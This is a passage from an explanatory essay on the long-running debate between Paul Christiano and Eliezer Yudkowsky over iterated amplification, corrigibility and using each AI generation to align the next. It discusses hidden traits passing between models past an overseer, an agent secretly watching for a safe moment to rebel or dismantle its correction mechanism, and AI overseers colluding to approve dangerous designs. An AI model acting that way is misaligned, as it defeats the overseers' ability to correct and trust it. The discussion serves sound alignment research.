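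michaelcohen expected the honest model to be the shorter one, since a treacherous model has to work out the truth and then also decide when to cheat. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, as when a short program writes a longer one and runs it. The number of bits that honesty costs, which had turned Christiano against ensembles in 2018, was still the point in dispute.

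He was also cautious about what a faithful copy would achieve. He thought the method might produce an aligned AI if one had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves problems no computer can, and used it to simulate HCH, his ideal tree of people. But he added that even this might fail, because HCH is "probably not aligned".

### Language models as imitators

In 2018 Yudkowsky called it "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people closely enough to stay smart and good inside a huge bureaucracy. Christiano quoted this passage in a 2022 comment on Soares and Bensinger's post *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* and wrote that progress in language models had made the passage look much worse. He expected inexact imitations of people to do useful work and to keep broadly agreeing with humans about what one ought to do. He thought they would probably still do so when many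 of them worked together, though he said this wasn't clear. He thought all this might well happen long before any system was powerful enough to imitate people only as a means to some other end, and that X-and-only-X would become a giant concern only at that stage.

Christiano asked readers not to take silence from Yudkowsky as agreement. Soares replied that the passage did not look much worse to him yet. He argued that we can learn little about powerful AIs from the good behavior of their weaker predecessors, just as we can learn little about whether humans will try to have as many offspring as possible from the fact that chimpanzees have many. He also doubted that language models would ever be able to program or do engineering without human help. They have since come much closer to this than he expected. Another commenter noted that people often say one thing and do another, so a faithful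 imitator would learn both to condemn lying and to lie.

Christiano was right that an AI could imitate people usefully while still far from superintelligent, a point that mattered a great deal in 2018. Language models did this, so developers did not need a dangerous AI to get started. But these models imitate the writing of millions of people rather than the behavior of a few vetted ones. Developers also train today's strongest models with reinforcement learning, often on whether a task succeeds, which recreates the situation of the Rubik's Cube program, so these models' good behavior is only partly evidence about imitation.

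### Copying a model instead of a person

The later rounds of iterated amplification copy groups that already contain AI agents, and a model can pass on things that a person can't. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, removed anything that wasn't a plain list, and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model chose the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before that training. They got a similar result with a model that earlier training had made malicious. A model trained on its numbers also became more malicious, even after they had removed numbers with sinister associations.

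The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. The researchers also proved that if a student and teacher begin with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A person shares no weights with a network, so traits can't pass this way when an AI copies a person directly. They could pass from A[n] to A[n+1] if engineers train each agent from the same base model, which is the cheapest way to do it. A hidden trait might then survive from round to round even if an overseer read every answer and found nothing wrong.

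The same process would also pass on good traits, so it would help if the first agent really were aligned. No human rewrote the answers in the experiments, whereas H does in Christiano's scheme, and this rewriting might weaken the signal. Engineers could also start each new agent from different weights, but they would then have to train it from scratch.

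## Using each generation to align the next: the exchanges from 2017 to 2026

In Christiano's scheme, earlier agents are responsible for catching faults before they pass to the next agent. Suppose agent n is aligned. Many copies of it, working with a human, are somewhat smarter than agent n+1, which developers want to train next. This group can grade agent n+1's work and look for situations in which it would misbehave. If the group does this well, agent n+1 is aligned too, and its copies can help supervise agent n+2. The argument is an induction, so it needs an aligned first agent and a step that never fails badly, and Yudkowsky doubted both.

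### The black box and the AI with an IQ of 199

The two men argued about this on Facebook in 2017, the year before the critique. Yudkowsky opened with what he called an oversimplified straw version of their disagreement. He wrote that Christiano treats "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning performs more and more faithfully, and wants to build something aligned out of many such operations. Yudkowsky expected the scheme to kill its builders before it finished even one of these operations. His reasoning was that to predict complicated human judgments, a training process has to select among candidate programs about as complex as a human mind, and the selected program may have aims of its own.

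Christiano called this picture mostly correct. He agreed that an arbitrarily large black box would kill the people who dealt with it. But he wrote that before anyone tries to produce an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can produce one with an IQ of 199. Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves a network through many small adjustments, so he expected intelligence to rise almost continuously. Developers would then have to preserve alignment through small increases, rather than align an AI far smarter than anything helping them.

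Buck Shlegeris, later a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but that nobody would have one. In this guessed reply, building even a dim aligned AI requires a learner powerful enough to produce dangerous optimizers, and a rival could skip the long chain of imitators and build the IQ-200 system directly.

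Christiano answered that the first agent would be a subhuman AI much like those of 2017. Anyone who thought the problem started with that agent could already predict either that developers could not align existing systems or that such systems could not take part in amplification. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky would make the second prediction, on the grounds that existing networks would help little without additions such as attention, memory and planning, and that daemons would appear with those additions.

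That prediction is one of the few in this dispute that later events could test. Today's language models are built around attention, one of the additions on Shlegeris's list, and the early ones did useful work without killing anyone. This supports the prediction much more than it supports the claim that the first agent would be aligned, which the induction also requires.

### The comparison with evolution

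Yudkowsky's main example of a training process that produced minds with the wrong aims is human evolution. In an interview that a commenter quoted below his 2018 critique, he compared natural selection to gradient descent. Selection optimized our ancestors only for spreading copies of their genes, but people ended up with hundreds of smaller goals that don't include it. He expected the same result from any current method that produced general intelligence. He thought that getting a powerful AI just to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe would be at least 90% of the work.

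Christiano replied that evolution had not tried to prevent this. A team that wanted an AI to care about X would train it on cases where X conflicts with other goals it might have picked up, and on cases where nobody appears to be watching. The team would also use what it learned about the AI's thinking to design harder tests. Evolution did none of this, so the comparison shows that the problem exists but little about how hard it is.

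He also thought training an AI to be corrigible was more like breeding an animal for docility than breeding it to care about some precise goal. He wrote that there was a reasonable chance people could already breed a race of docile superhumans with the basic methods they know.

The first reply is good. The second is less convincing, because breeders judge docility by behavior, and no animal they have tamed understood what they were selecting for. A superhuman might understand it and pretend to be docile. To rule that out, Christiano needs the overseer to be about as smart as the creature it is judging, so his reply depends on the induction again.

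### Squiggles, and a wide margin around catastrophe

Later in 2018 Alex Zhu, who had discussed the scheme with Christiano many times, posted a FAQ about it. Christiano endorsed it as a reasonable account of his views. In each round the FAQ describes, the group is much stronger than the old agent, and the new agent's strength falls between the two. The group audits the new agent at random and severely penalizes any sign of subversion.

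The FAQ also explains why the induction is about corrigibility. An instruction passed through 100 well-meaning assistants may come out badly distorted, and so could a detailed picture of what people want. A corrigible agent watches for such distortions and checks with its overseers when it is unsure. Christiano therefore expected corrigibility to improve from round to round, even if the agents never got every human preference right.

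Yudkowsky responded below the FAQ with a long comment. He wrote that training a network to do X produces something that mostly does X and has a lot of "weird squiggles". Image classifiers already showed this, since an ordinary-looking picture can make a network give an absurd label. He expected a powerful AI to run into its own squiggles often, because any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one. He thought that more computing power would not remove the squiggles, and that large ones might amount to daemons.

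A squiggly agent would also be bad at training the next agent. Yudkowsky added that a person with an IQ of 100 would not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 in a thousand years. The first agent would therefore have to be very smart, and so very dangerous, before it could be useful as a trainer.

Yudkowsky also thought the schedule was unrealistic. He understood Christiano to be allowing about six months to get a complicated recursive system working. If that were realistic, he wrote, generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fakes and another tries to spot them, would have worked the first time. Christiano replied that, according to their inventor, they did work on the night he thought of them. GANs were also unstable, but Christiano said he would be fine with alignment going as GANs had, since teams could experiment first on smaller systems, where failure would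 not be catastrophic.

Christiano compared his goal to writing a cryptography library. Getting the library to work takes time, and the first few attempts to scale it up expose mistakes. After that, as computers get faster, people run the same algorithms with larger security settings and their messages stay secret. Christiano gave more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is a task of this kind, and read Yudkowsky as more than 90% confident that it isn't. He did not think this difference explained their larger disagreement. He also took seriously the possibility that alignment would need constant ad hoc work, and even if he became certain of that, he would still be far from MIRI's public position.

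As for the squiggles, Christiano did not need the agent to match its target exactly. Developers would keep training it on the strange inputs it actually met, and most errors would shrink. The dangerous errors are those nobody can recover from, such as an agent deciding that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. To prevent these, he wanted the agent to keep a very wide safety margin, staying far enough from anything irreversible that it could be wrong about exactly where catastrophe begins. This works only if keeping the margin does not make the agent much worse at its job, and if trainers can tell agents that keep it from agents that would someday cross it.

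One commenter doubted that the margin would be enough for an ambitious task. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of almost every decision it makes. Developers could split the task into small decisions and have several copies of the AI vote on each. This protects against scattered mistakes, but not against mistakes that all the copies make because they share a faulty picture of the world. Christiano replied to a related objection that any decision-maker faces such difficulties, so the question is whether an unaligned rival would handle them better. That may show that an aligned AI can compete, but it does not solve the problem of shared mistakes.

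### The mind that believes 51 is prime

Yudkowsky next argued that deference is unnatural for a mind. He asked readers to imagine a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). It acts on this belief even when doing so hurts it, never learns to work around the error, and is otherwise perfectly competent. Yudkowsky thought that a fairly simple design for such a mind probably exists, but that nobody would find it by training a network on examples of what people think such a mind would do, because nearly everything else the mind learned would conflict with the belief.

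He thought corrigibility was similar, since almost any effective way of thinking leads away from deferring to someone else. He could imagine a person with an IQ of 100 deferring to aliens who eat babies, but found it harder to imagine if the person had an IQ of 1,000, understood the aliens completely and was rewriting their own mind.

A later commenter identified a gap in the analogy. An agent that learns more will give up the belief about 51 because it is false, but a wish to leave other people in charge of their own affairs is not a factual claim, and it isn't obvious what the agent could learn that would refute it. Yudkowsky's case then depends on his other premise, that pursuing goals competently itself works against deference, which he presented as an intuition that was hard to convey.

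Christiano thought Yudkowsky was asking whether an AI trained to be corrigible in one situation would stay corrigible in a new one. Christiano's plan did not rely on that. He was asking whether agents can be combined without creating new incorrigible optimization, and how much larger a network must be to behave corrigibly on every input.

Another commenter imagined an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on being corrigible and a well-hidden 1% on watching for a safe moment to rebel. The commenter argued that only a complete understanding of the network would expose it. Christiano agreed that this was the threat but didn't think the defense required complete understanding. He suggested that a tester that shares part of the agent's network might use that same 1% to work out which situations would set off a rebellion. The tester could also have an easier task than the agent, such as finding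 any input that makes the agent's reasoning look even slightly suspicious.

### Airplanes and birds

Yudkowsky also objected to judging thoughts one step at a time. He wrote that if people could tell from inspecting a single step whether such steps would add up to an intelligent, aligned mind, they would have solved alignment and could build the mind directly. He also argued that much thinking is never put into words. Someone who can talk about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks something essential, and an overseer would have to judge that wordless learning too. He doubted that recursion could produce what nobody knows how to produce directly, and pointed out that engineers did not make airplanes by combining birds into platforms and platforms into bigger platforms.

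Christiano conceded much of this. He wrote that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI without amplification, with enormous resources, and that this was a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. He guessed that half of their disagreement was about this and the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent can rule out the worst case.

But he still saw a use for the recursion, because it could speed up an AI that was already safe. People might be able to tell which steps are safe without knowing which are effective, and an AI built directly from safe steps could be hopelessly slow. Go is again the example. The search inside AlphaGo Zero would play perfectly with unlimited computation, and repeated training lets the program play well with a practical amount.

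### The guarantee that the induction lacked

Christiano hoped to establish that each generation performs well on average and never engages in incorrigible optimization. A commenter noticed that these two properties are not enough to ensure the same of the next generation, because the group training a new agent must also detect any incorrigible optimization that training has introduced. A well-meaning group that is good at most tasks might miss an obscure kind.

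Christiano answered that one of the group's tasks would be to search for any input on which the new agent behaves malignly. The commenter replied that a group could be good at this for every agent except the one it was currently testing. Christiano explained that about half of the group's work would be testing the current agent repeatedly, so failing at that would severely lower its average performance. If the group fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are wasted, but it doesn't follow that the new agent can fail catastrophically on 10% of its inputs.

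He based this on a kind of guarantee from learning theory. For any sequence of tasks S, and any model M that the learner A is able to match,

average score of A on S > average score of M on S − a small constant

The commenter pointed out that A might get the next 1,000 tests wrong and still satisfy the guarantee. Christiano replied that the answer was to run 1,001 tests, which would still be a tiny fraction of the training. The commenter asked what would happen if such a run of failures came after training, in a changed world, when human feedback might be far too slow. Christiano granted that this could happen. He thought that if amplification worked at all, developers could more likely than not reduce the human's part to very small questions or remove it.

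The formula compares A with the best model it could have learned, so the guarantee is only reassuring if some learnable model can pass the tests. If every learnable model would miss a well-hidden plan, A can miss it too and the guarantee still holds. Christiano accepted this, writing that if there is no way to train a certifiably benign model, "then we are just screwed anyway". The induction therefore depends on worst-case reliability, one of the two problems he had told Yudkowsky were hard.

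### The 2021 conversations

In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano was still relatively optimistic about iterated amplification. He expected it to share subproblems with the eventual solution even if it wasn't the solution itself. He cared more than MIRI did about building aligned AIs that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities.

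Christiano and Yudkowsky argued again in late 2021, in a series of online chats that MIRI published almost unedited. They mostly discussed the speed of AI progress rather than amplification. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that existing technology such as the language model GPT-3 would grow steadily more powerful as developers added computing power over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build an AGI, and that once somebody did, the AGI would quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

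The size of jumps in AI capability matters to the plan of using each generation to align the next, because an AI with an IQ of 199 can't help align one with an IQ of 300 if the smarter one is built first. One test case was EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky suggested that a leap this large might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano accepted an estimate that it needed about a quarter of the data its predecessor did, and thought the true gain was probably larger. But he put the gains of the two previous years at roughly fourfold and twofold, and few people had been working on the problem. He expected much smaller surprises in areas where companies were investing heavily, so this one result could not settle their disagreement.

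Amplification and overseers came up more in Yudkowsky's conversations with other people. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was optimistic about rewarding agents for limited tasks, using human feedback and some version of iterated amplification. Rohin Shah, another researcher, suggested AI assistants that would label the parts of a neural network, translate the network into readable code, and search for inputs that make it misbehave.

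Yudkowsky answered that "AIs helping us with alignment" can mean very different things. He said an AI that helps with literature reviews is safe but changes little, while one that can explain how to build a trustworthy superintelligence is powerful enough to kill everyone. He counted Shah's assistants among the clever tricks for reading networks that people would try anyway, and said they might give developers stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. Shah replied that training on the bad inputs would change the system. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that such changes would fail in more powerful systems, and neither persuaded the other.

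### One critical try

In 2022, Yudkowsky set out his pessimism at length in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Several items continue the argument of 2018. He replaces his earlier example of a mind that believes 51 is prime with an arithmetic program trained to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. His comparison with evolution now includes timing. People drifted away from spreading their genes only after they had become generally intelligent and invented things like contraception, and the change was fast. If AI follows the same pattern, good behavior in the early generations would be poor evidence about later ones.

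The essay also argues against AI overseers, because an AI that checks another AI's work might approve a dangerous design in return for a share of the gains. That would be a serious problem for Christiano's scheme, whose overseer consists largely of AI copies.

Above all, Yudkowsky argued that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if misaligned. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed about the critical try but thought Yudkowsky often conflated it with the claim that nobody can learn from failures beforehand. As in 2018, Christiano expected people to learn a lot from such failures. For example, AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it.

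The charge is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky grants in his essay that weaker systems can teach us "all sorts of information". He claims that some of the worst problems won't appear until systems are dangerous, and that fixes that worked on weaker systems may then fail together. Christiano further replied by returning to his induction argument, saying that by the time an AI is capable enough to take over, people may already have aligned AIs almost as capable. He also rejected Yudkowsky's arguments that imitating human thought cannot produce a powerful AI and that AI overseers will inevitably collude.

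### Where the two men stand now

Yudkowsky has not changed his position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares reject the plan to have AIs solve alignment, arguing that an AI capable of solving it would already be too dangerous to trust. Shlegeris attributed much the same objection to him in 2017.

Christiano has become far more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He said most people could die, and announced he was joining the OpenAI nonprofit's safety team. Semafor described him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe.

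Christiano can expect trouble soon without having given up on amplification. His alarm is as consistent with the view that developers have not solved alignment in time as with Yudkowsky's view that the method could never have solved it. But it is hard to reconcile with the decades of steady growth he described in 2021. That matters because the induction needs time at every step to check one generation before training the next.
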